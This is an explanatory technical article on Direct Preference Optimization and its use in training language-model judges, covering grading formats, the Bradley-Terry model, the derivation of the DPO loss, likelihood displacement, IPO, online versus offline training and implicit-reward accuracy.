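# Direct Preference Optimization for training AI judges, and how such judges fail

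## Language models as graders

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better than the other. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers first applied DPO to chat models. Some now also use it to train judges, which are language models that grade model outputs by giving a score, assigning a class, or choosing between two answers.

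### Why developers grade with models

Developers who change a model or its instructions need to check whether its outputs improved. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, compares three kinds of graders for this: code, people and language models. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, and it suits tasks with a definite result, such as writing a program that must pass tests. But it is brittle, because a check for an exact string fails a correct answer written in another form. Human experts give the most trusted grades, but they are slow and expensive. Language models can grade free-form text in bulk, but they cost more than code, can give different grades on different runs, and must be checked regularly against human grades. The guide gives the example of Descript, a company with a video-editing agent, which moved from grading by hand to using model graders. Its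 product team writes the criteria, and people check the grades periodically.

Automatic grading of text is older than chat models. BLEU and ROUGE, two long-standing metrics, count how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. A good summary can share few words with the reference. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) notes that these metrics often correlate only weakly with human judgement on complex or creative tasks.

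Language models are also attractive as graders because they can grade a large number of answers. Anthropic's *Building evals and test cases* recommends using many questions with slightly noisier automatic grading over a few questions that people grade carefully. This is sound advice if the errors are random, because random errors average out over many questions. Adding questions does not remove a consistent bias, however, and much of the research on judges is about such biases.

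*On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for judges beyond evaluation. A judge can reward a model's outputs during training, or it can pick the best of several candidate answers when the model is in use. Training needs far more grades than any panel of people could give, and a judge's mistakes there affect what the next model learns as well as distorting the measurement.

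### What a judge reads and writes

*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a judge's input into three parts: a protocol, which states the grading task and its criteria; the request given to the graded model; and one or two responses to that request. The judge then writes a rationale, which is its reasoning in prose, and a verdict, which is its final decision. Some judges write only the verdict.

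Judging comes in three main formats. In a single rating, the judge scores one answer, for example from 1 to 5. In a choice between two answers, it picks the better one. In classification, it decides whether an answer meets a requirement, usually yes or no. Singh and colleagues call the choice between two answers the dominant format. Ratings are more flexible because their scores can be used to compare any number of answers, but a five-point scale leaves many ties.

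The example below adapts a sample output from Wang and colleagues.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Choose the response, A or B, that better follows the instruction. |
| Request | Describe how technology has changed the way people work. |
| Responses | A: a good general overview. B: a longer account with more particulars. |
| Rationale | Both responses carry out the instruction. A gives a sound overview, but B covers the effects on the workplace in more detail. |
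| Verdict | B |

Almost all of this output is rationale, and a single letter determines the grade. The rationale makes the verdict easier to check, but it is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Silva and colleagues list unreliable and invented rationales among the known weaknesses of judges.

### Token probabilities

A language model judge writes a verdict such as "B" the way it writes any text, one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one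 token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Because of the random draw, the same judge can return different verdicts on the same input.

The probabilities can also serve directly as a grade. Jurafsky and Martin classify a sentence as positive or negative by asking the model for the sentence's sentiment and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A judge can choose between two responses labeled "A" and "B" by comparing the probabilities of those labels in the same way. The size of the gap roughly measures the model's confidence.

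A model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

An earlier chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025) has a worked case, from a much simpler model that looks back only one word. For the sentence "I want English food", including a marker for the end of the sentence, the factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68. Their product is about 0.000031. Five factors already give a tiny number, and for an answer of several hundred tokens the product can become too small for a computer to store. Programs therefore work with logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the example, with natural logarithms:

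−1.39 − 1.11 − 6.81 − 0.69 − 0.39 ≈ −10.4

No token has a probability above 1, so adding a token can never raise this sum. A long answer therefore tends to have a much lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality, which is a problem for anyone grading answers by their probabilities. The rare word "English" also accounts for well over half of the total here, so a low log-probability may reflect an unusual word rather than a bad sentence.

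### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model's probabilities reflect how likely a text is, not how good it is. Information about quality has to come from elsewhere, and the most common source is preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. People, an automatic check of the answer, or another judge can mark the pairs. Comparing outputs is easier than scoring each one from scratch, and a ranking of four answers yields six pairs.

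The usual way to get from such pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, also called its reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the two scores. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give it in this form:

p(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

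Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives a shorter version:

p = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic sigmoid, σ, turns any number into a probability. Applied to the difference between two answers' scores, it gives 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 for a gap of 1, about 0.88 for a gap of 2 and about 0.95 for a gap of 3. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, and a score of 4 means little without another answer to the same question to compare it with.

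To train an explicit reward model on this formula, developers take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, training then lowers the loss log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_preferred)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded preference. The loss is about 0.31 if the preferred answer leads by 1 and about 1.31 if it trails by 1. When it trails, training pushes the two scores harder in the right direction. DPO uses the same formula but trains the language model itself, with no separate reward model.

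The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because it gives each answer a single score and no three scores can produce that pattern. It also treats all raters as one. If seven people in ten prefer the shorter of two answers, the model gives that answer a modestly higher score and does not record that the raters wanted different things.

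### Three uses of preference-tuned models

Models trained on preference pairs can grade in three ways, and much confusion comes from assuming that a finding about one also holds for another.

A chat model tuned with DPO can grade answers without generating any text. Each answer gets an implicit reward, which is β, a constant set in training, times the difference between the answer's log-probability under the tuned model (the policy) and under the reference model (a frozen copy from before the tuning). Of two answers, the one with the higher implicit reward wins. This is the answer that tuning made more likely, relative to its starting probability. Lambert and colleagues used this method with openly available chat models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2. The method needs probabilities from both models, so it cannot be used when the reference model is not public.

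DPO can also train a dedicated judge. The training data are judgement pairs, each containing two judgements of the same case, usually one with the right verdict and one with a wrong verdict. The trained judge writes its verdict as text, with or without a rationale. Wang and colleagues trained three such judges, called SFR-Judge, with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters.

The simplest option is the prompted judge, a general chat model asked to grade. A typical example is GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues use as a baseline. Jurafsky and Martin describe training on preferences as the last of three stages in building a large language model, so a prompted judge has normally learned from preference pairs too. But those pairs were about how to answer a user, not how to grade, and the developer may have used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. A flaw in a prompted judge is therefore only indirect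 evidence about DPO.

A prompted judge and a DPO-trained judge both read two answers one after the other, so the order can affect the verdict. An implicit reward is calculated separately for each answer, so a study that finds prompted judges prefer the first answer doesn't apply to it. Answer length, however, can affect all three.

### How researchers test judges

Testing a judge requires cases with a known right verdict. For choices and classifications, researchers report accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label. For ratings, they often report the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in step. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than humans do still has a perfect correlation. Silva and colleagues also mention Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that adjusts for chance matches.

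People who label preferences disagree, so Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for some widely used sets of human preferences at 60 to 70%. A judge that scores 68% on one of these sets may have little left to gain. Verifiable labels avoid this problem. Singh and colleagues took olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers and paired one correct solution with one incorrect solution from the same model, so that a judge could not succeed by recognising a stronger model's style. These pairs cover only mathematics, and skill at spotting incorrect solutions may not carry over to judging essays or medical advice.

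For choices between two answers, Singh and colleagues use a stricter measure called consistent accuracy. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and must pick the better answer both times to be counted correct. A judge that always picks the first answer shown gets 50% on ordinary accuracy over the two orders but 0% on consistent accuracy. Random guessing gives a consistent accuracy of 25%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did poorly against that baseline when prompted to judge without any training in judging. It scored 30.8% on solutions from older, weaker models and 27.8% on solutions from newer, stronger ones. The larger Mistral-24B scored 40.8% and 38.0%.

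Scores from different studies are often not comparable on this point. Wang and colleagues also ran most of their two-answer tests in both orders, but their main results use the better of the two runs, and they analyse consistency separately. The same judge would score considerably lower under the rule Singh and colleagues apply.

Two benchmarks recur throughout this literature. RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, measures how often a grader prefers the verified better of two answers to prompts about chat, safety and reasoning, where guessing would score 50%. In RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), the grader must pick the one right answer from four on most of the 1,865 prompts. This lowers the chance level to 25%, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Five of its six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and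 focus (whether an answer stays on topic). The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether a grader puts every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one of the right ones.

Both benchmarks were designed for reward models, which score each answer alone, so they need some adaptation for prompted judges. Malik and colleagues tried asking judges either to pick the best of the four answers or to rate each one separately, and kept whichever method worked better for each model. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the four answers, asks for the best one and leaves out Ties, so its averages cover five domains instead of six. In the factuality domain, an answer is labeled accurate or inaccurate when two language models independently agree, and people only spot-check the labels. A judge that shares those models'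 mistakes will be marked correct when it repeats them.

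## How DPO differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO can start from the same preference pairs, and in theory they lead to the same model. RLHF uses a separate reward model, and DPO does not. The experiments in this section used chat models and small test models, not judges. But DPO trains a judge by the same procedure, using judgements instead of answers, so the judge can develop the same faults.

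### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained language model learns to imitate the answers in a set of good demonstrations. Each demonstration is a prompt with an answer from a person or a stronger model.

Developers then build an explicit reward model. The SFT model generates two answers to each prompt, people mark the better one, and the reward model is trained on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. These human labels typically cost less than demonstrations, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

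In the last stage the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes, r is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref, which is normally the SFT model. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers. It equals 0 when the two models are identical and is positive otherwise, so a larger β penalizes the policy more for moving away from π_ref.

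The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

This last stage takes the most computation and memory. Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot adjust the policy by differentiating the reward directly and need a reinforcement learning algorithm instead. The classic choice is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update can move the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists four models that must be in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The policy must also generate new answers for every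 update. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes some newer algorithms that do not need the value model. One of them, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO rests on the fact that the goal above has an exact solution. For any fixed reward r, the best policy is:

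π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of these products over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

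This second form also shows why the solution is right. Substituting it for r turns the goal for each prompt into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is 0, which happens only when π equals π*.

Take a prompt with just three possible answers and β = 0.1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy's probability | β log(π* / π_ref) |
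|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.28 | −0.077 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.023 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.123 |

Answer C has the highest reward but not the highest probability, because its starting probability was only 0.10. With β = 1, the policy would hardly change, giving the three answers probabilities of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12.

For real text nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels. In the table, each value in the last column is 0.077 below the true reward, yet the gaps between answers are still exactly 0.1 and 0.2. Those values are the implicit rewards. The probability that a preferred answer y_w beats a rejected answer y_l therefore needs nothing but the two models' probabilities:

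p(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The last step is to replace the unknown best policy π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and to take the negative logarithm of the probability:

loss = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The expression inside σ is the margin. The DPO loss is the loss for training an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward replacing that model's score. Computing it requires preference pairs, the model being trained and a reference model, but no reward model, value model or sampling. Because the answers in the pairs are fixed, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training starts.

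Rafailov and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can match any Bradley-Terry reward function up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Writing rewards this way therefore restricts the reward very little, because two reward functions that differ only by such an amount produce the same preferences and the same best policy. It also makes implicit rewards, like other Bradley-Terry scores, comparable only between answers to the same prompt.

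### The gradient and a worked example

The gradient of the loss determines how each pair changes the model. Writing m for the margin, it is:

−β × σ(−m) × (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x))

Gradient descent pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with a strength set by the factor σ(−m). This factor is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong ordering. It is 0.5 at the start, close to 1 for pairs the model has badly wrong, and close to 0 for pairs it has clearly right, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

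Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred output a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one −46. The table follows this pair to two different ends:

| | Start | Intended result | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −45 | −42 | −50 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −46 | −48 | −70 |
| Implicit reward, preferred | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.2 | −2.4 |
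| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Implied probability of the right order | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

In the intended result, the preferred output's log-probability has risen by 3 and the rejected output's has fallen by 2. Multiplying these changes by β = 0.1 gives implicit rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, a margin of 0.5. The preferred output is now about 20 times as likely as before, since exp(3) ≈ 20, but the model's implied confidence in the ordering is only 0.62 because β is small. A confidence of 0.9 requires a margin of about 2.2, so the gap between the two log-probabilities must widen by 22 at β = 0.1, but by only 4.4 at β = 0.5. A small β therefore lets the policy move a long way from the reference model.

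### When the preferred output becomes less likely

In the last column, both outputs have become less likely. The preferred output's log-probability has fallen by 5, which makes it about 150 times less likely than at the start. The rejected output's log-probability has fallen much further, so the margin is larger and the loss, which training minimises, is lower than in the intended result.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the preferred outputs falls as the loss falls. This is common in practice, and it also happens outside the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on test data and found that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected answers had dropped sharply.

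Probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the two outputs lose goes to other outputs. If it goes to answers that are just as good, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", the displacement does no harm. To see where it goes, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

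The cause is how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and training on a pair pushes the model's internal state along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels what they share, including much of their negative meaning. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No", and any token whose vector points that way gains probability. For longer outputs, the model's internal states along the two texts also matter. Razin and colleagues turned this into a similarity score for pairs and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Training on the most similar pairs severely lowered the log-probabilities of preferred answers, while training on the least similar pairs raised them.

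The damage can also be serious in realistic training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote its own candidate answers, and for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so training mostly pushed one refusal above another. Refusal rates on the training prompts instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For general instruction following, where DPO has a good record, they think displacement is often harmless.

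Pal and colleagues (2024), who proposed a variant called DPO-Positive, offered an earlier explanation of displacement. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal's team blamed pairs with a low edit distance, meaning pairs that differ in only a few tokens, and added a term to the loss that supports the preferred output. The added term has held up better than the explanation. When Razin's team tested edit distance on UltraFeedback, it did not predict displacement, whereas their own score did.

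The added term is usually an SFT term, a weight times the negative log-probability of the preferred output. It helps because the DPO loss depends only on the margin, while the SFT term falls as the preferred output becomes more likely. With a weight of 0.05 in the example above, the total loss is 0.47 + 2.10 = 2.57 for the intended result and 0.14 + 2.50 = 2.64 for displacement, so the intended result now has the lower loss. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusal rates further. Some developers add an SFT term when training judges, where two judgements of the same case may be nearly identical except for the verdict.

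### Labels that push the margin without limit

DPO's loss never reaches zero. It falls from 0.13 at a margin of 2 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, so widening the margin always lowers the loss slightly. Whether this causes problems depends on the labels, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

If 80% of raters prefer one answer and the data reflect this split, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where the implied probability is 0.8. But if every label favours the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The Bradley-Terry model can express a preference of 100% only through an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of exactly 0. This is true for every value of β, so β no longer keeps the policy near the reference model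 as it should.

Small samples make such one-sided labels common. If each rater has an 80% chance of preferring one answer, three independent raters will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with a single label always looks unanimous. Judgement pairs are an extreme case, because a right verdict is by definition preferred to a wrong one.

An explicit reward model has the same infinite target but doesn't reach it in practice. Developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and gives finite scores, and the KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that DPO loses this accidental protection by skipping the reward model. Developers can still limit the margin in practice by stopping DPO training early.

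Their own remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that is smallest when the gap between the two log-probabilities is exactly 1/(2β) wider than in the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes this target as a constant margin over the reference model. With β = 0.1 the target is 5. The gap in the intended result above also widens by 5 (a gain of 3 and a loss of 2), so the IPO loss there is 0. In the displaced case the gap has widened by 19, and IPO would push it back toward 5. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one of its training methods on IPO for the same reason, namely that DPO's implicit reward has no upper bound and can outweigh the KL term.

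IPO does not prevent displacement, however, because it fixes only the size of the gap, and log-probabilities of −50 and −56 also meet the target of 5. Razin and colleagues repeated their experiments with IPO and found similar displacement. The evidence from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that IPO improves on DPO comes from simple problems with a few possible actions, so it confirms the mathematics more than it measures the benefit for language models.

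### What the equivalence assumes

DPO produces the same model as RLHF with less computation when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the preference pairs cover the possible answers adequately, and training finds the exact optimum.

Circular preferences, which break the Bradley-Terry condition, can arise even when every rater is consistent. Zeng and colleagues give the example of three raters who rank three answers. From best to worst, one ranks them 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1 and the last 1, 2, 3. Their pooled preferences are circular because two of the three raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. This problem affects standard RLHF as much as DPO because both use the same model of preferences.

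DPO and RLHF differ in how they treat answers that the preference data do not cover. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example from an earlier comparison. The reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer 0, and the data contain a single pair, in which the first answer beats the second. RLHF puts all probability on the first answer. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has probability 0 and the first has more than 0. A policy that gives the third answer 90% of the probability and the first 10% therefore also minimizes the loss, although the data do not include the third answer and the reference model would never write it.

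RLHF avoids this result because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own answers. If the policy drifts towards the third answer, it will generate that answer and the penalty will rise. In DPO, the reference model enters the loss only through the answers in the dataset, so there is no penalty on other answers. The example is extreme because real language models do not give any answer a probability of exactly 0, but displacement is a milder form of the same problem.

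Real training never optimises exactly. DPO's derivation assumes the policy can set the probability of each answer separately, but a real network has shared parameters, so changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Training also stops well before any optimum. DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback can therefore produce different policies, even though they have the same theoretical optimum.

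### Fixed data and fresh samples

In practice, the most important difference is where the training answers come from. RLHF trains on answers the current policy has just written. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, which may contain few of the policy's current mistakes. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, add two differences. An explicit reward model can reduce the effect of some wrong labels, while DPO tends to fit them. RLHF with a value model can also assign credit token by token, whereas DPO compares whole outputs, so one mistake in a long chain of reasoning counts against the whole chain. They recommend DPO where computing power is limited and preferences are clear-cut, and RLHF for open-ended tasks and complex reasoning.

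DPO did better than PPO in the first experiments. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by current standards, to write positive film reviews, summarise forum posts and respond to users. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

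These results depended partly on how the team prompted GPT-4 to judge. When the team asked only which summary covered the important points better, DPO appeared to lose to PPO, winning 47% of direct comparisons. DPO won 54% when the team also asked which summary was more concise, and 58% with human raters. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The team used the prompt that asked about conciseness for its main results on summaries.

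Later comparisons mostly favour reinforcement learning over standard DPO. Zeng and colleagues cite a test on dialogues about helpful and harmless behaviour, in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with 28% ties. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) found that DPO did much better than SFT on one synthetic arithmetic task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and that GRPO did better still. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary for getting the most out of a language model.

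But these comparisons change two things at once, the loss and the source of the answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with known answers, pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one for DPO. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the solutions before training. In the other versions, a copy of the policy wrote new solutions during training, and the team updated that copy every 100 steps, every 10 steps or at every step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of test problems:

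| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, copy updated at every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the possible gain on Math500. With fresh solutions, DPO did as well as GRPO, and the copy of the model generating them could lag 100 steps behind training without clearly hurting results. The AMC23 figures have standard errors of four to seven points, so differences on that test are weak evidence. On these tasks, DPO's disadvantage came from stale data, not its loss function.

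The pattern was the same for open-ended requests, where an explicit reward model chose the better and worse answers. Fully online DPO raised win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, by 56.6% in relative terms over offline DPO, and scores on the similar Arena-Hard by 45.6%. Prompted judges graded both tests. Answers also grew longer in training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the team used a length-adjusted reward to choose among saved versions of each model.

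Fresh answers may also reduce displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues added an SFT term to online DPO on the mathematics problems and saw no benefit, which they attribute to the log-probabilities of preferred solutions not having fallen much in the first place. But their pairs always contrasted a correct solution with an incorrect one. In the refusal experiment, displacement was severe even though the models had written their own answers, once, before training, so how much the two outputs differ probably matters too.

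Online DPO loses much of what made DPO attractive. Developers again need a reward model, a judge or an automatic check to label each new answer, as well as a system for generating text during training. Training also becomes less stable. On the mathematics problems, the length of the answers could collapse when the reference model stayed fixed, and performance fell with it. Online DPO still uses less memory than GRPO, because it updates the model on two answers per prompt rather than a larger group.

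For mathematics and code, developers increasingly skip preference labels. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right or the program passes its tests. Developers can also train judges this way on cases with known answers, because the judges' verdicts can be checked.

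## Grading with a DPO model's own probabilities

A DPO model's implicit rewards can be as accurate as those of an explicit reward model on data similar to the training data, but a change of wording can easily make them wrong.

### Computing the score

To score a finished answer, a program computes its log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, subtracts the second from the first and multiplies the difference by β. Here is an example with β = 0.1:

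| | Answer A (long) | Answer B (short) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, policy | −120 | −60 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −128 | −63 |
| Difference | 8 | 3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Answer A wins because DPO training raised its log-probability more than B's, even though the policy is still far more likely to write B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap of 0.5 means a 62% chance that A is better. A different β would change this probability but not the winner, since β multiplies both rewards equally.

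Scoring takes one pass through each model per answer, with no text to generate. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a fallback for when the reference model is unavailable, which is to treat every reference probability as 1. The score is then β times the policy's log-probability. In the example, B would now win, −6 to −12, and short answers would generally have an advantage.

Implicit rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, so no fixed threshold separates good answers from bad ones. The method can be used to choose between answers or rank them, but not to rate a single answer from 1 to 5 or decide whether it meets a requirement.

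Comparing log-probabilities also gives a lot of weight to differences between very unlikely tokens. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes this problem in a comparison of the Llama and Gemma base models on single tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in ten million, the log-probabilities differ by 4.6. For a token with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, they differ by only 0.7, even though this is the only one of the two tokens that either model is likely to write. The paper corrects for this by multiplying each difference by the average of the two probabilities, which leaves 0.31 for the common token and almost nothing for the rare one.

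### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Explicit and implicit reward models can learn from the same pairs with the same loss. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested whether the two are also equally accurate. They trained both kinds from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF (conversations with Claude) and Chatbot Arena (conversations in which users compared two models). They tested each model on unseen pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets.

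Implicit rewards and explicit reward models were about equally accurate on unseen pairs from the training dataset, averaging 76.7% and 76.6% over the nine combinations of model and training set. On the other datasets, implicit rewards averaged 63.5% and explicit reward models 66.3%, and the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. Lin and colleagues put the shortfall of implicit rewards at 3% on average and 7% at most. But both kinds lost more than ten points on unfamiliar data, so a mismatch between training data and task reduced accuracy more than the choice of reward model did.

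Datasets from different sources differ in both prompts and answers, so the team also varied one at a time, using Gemma-2B. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the answers with ones from two versions of Llama-3-8B. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

Implicit rewards sometimes scored higher, however. After training on Chatbot Arena, Gemma-2B scored 60.1% on RewardBench with implicit rewards and 56.3% as an explicit reward model. On the reasoning questions, the scores were 73.6% and 62.0%. After training on either of the other two datasets, the explicit model led on RewardBench by about six or seven points.

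An explicit reward model also did better than a DPO model's implicit rewards on a more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to each question in different styles, then write a more specific prompt to suit each answer. For example, a terse, formal answer to a question about armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A grader has to notice which style the prompt calls for. The explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 8B family ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly. The implicit rewards of the DPO model from the same family ranked 55.4% correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zhou and Li tested released models, so they did not control the training as Lin and colleagues did.

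### Recognising good answers without writing them

One proposed explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model might have to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them, because raising an answer's implicit reward means raising its probability. An explicit reward model only has to learn to recognise good answers.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that this explanation is wrong. The implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is. They prove that a model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β), which is about 2.7 when δ equals β. A model that at first wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore rank answers perfectly while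 writing a correct one less than three times in a billion.

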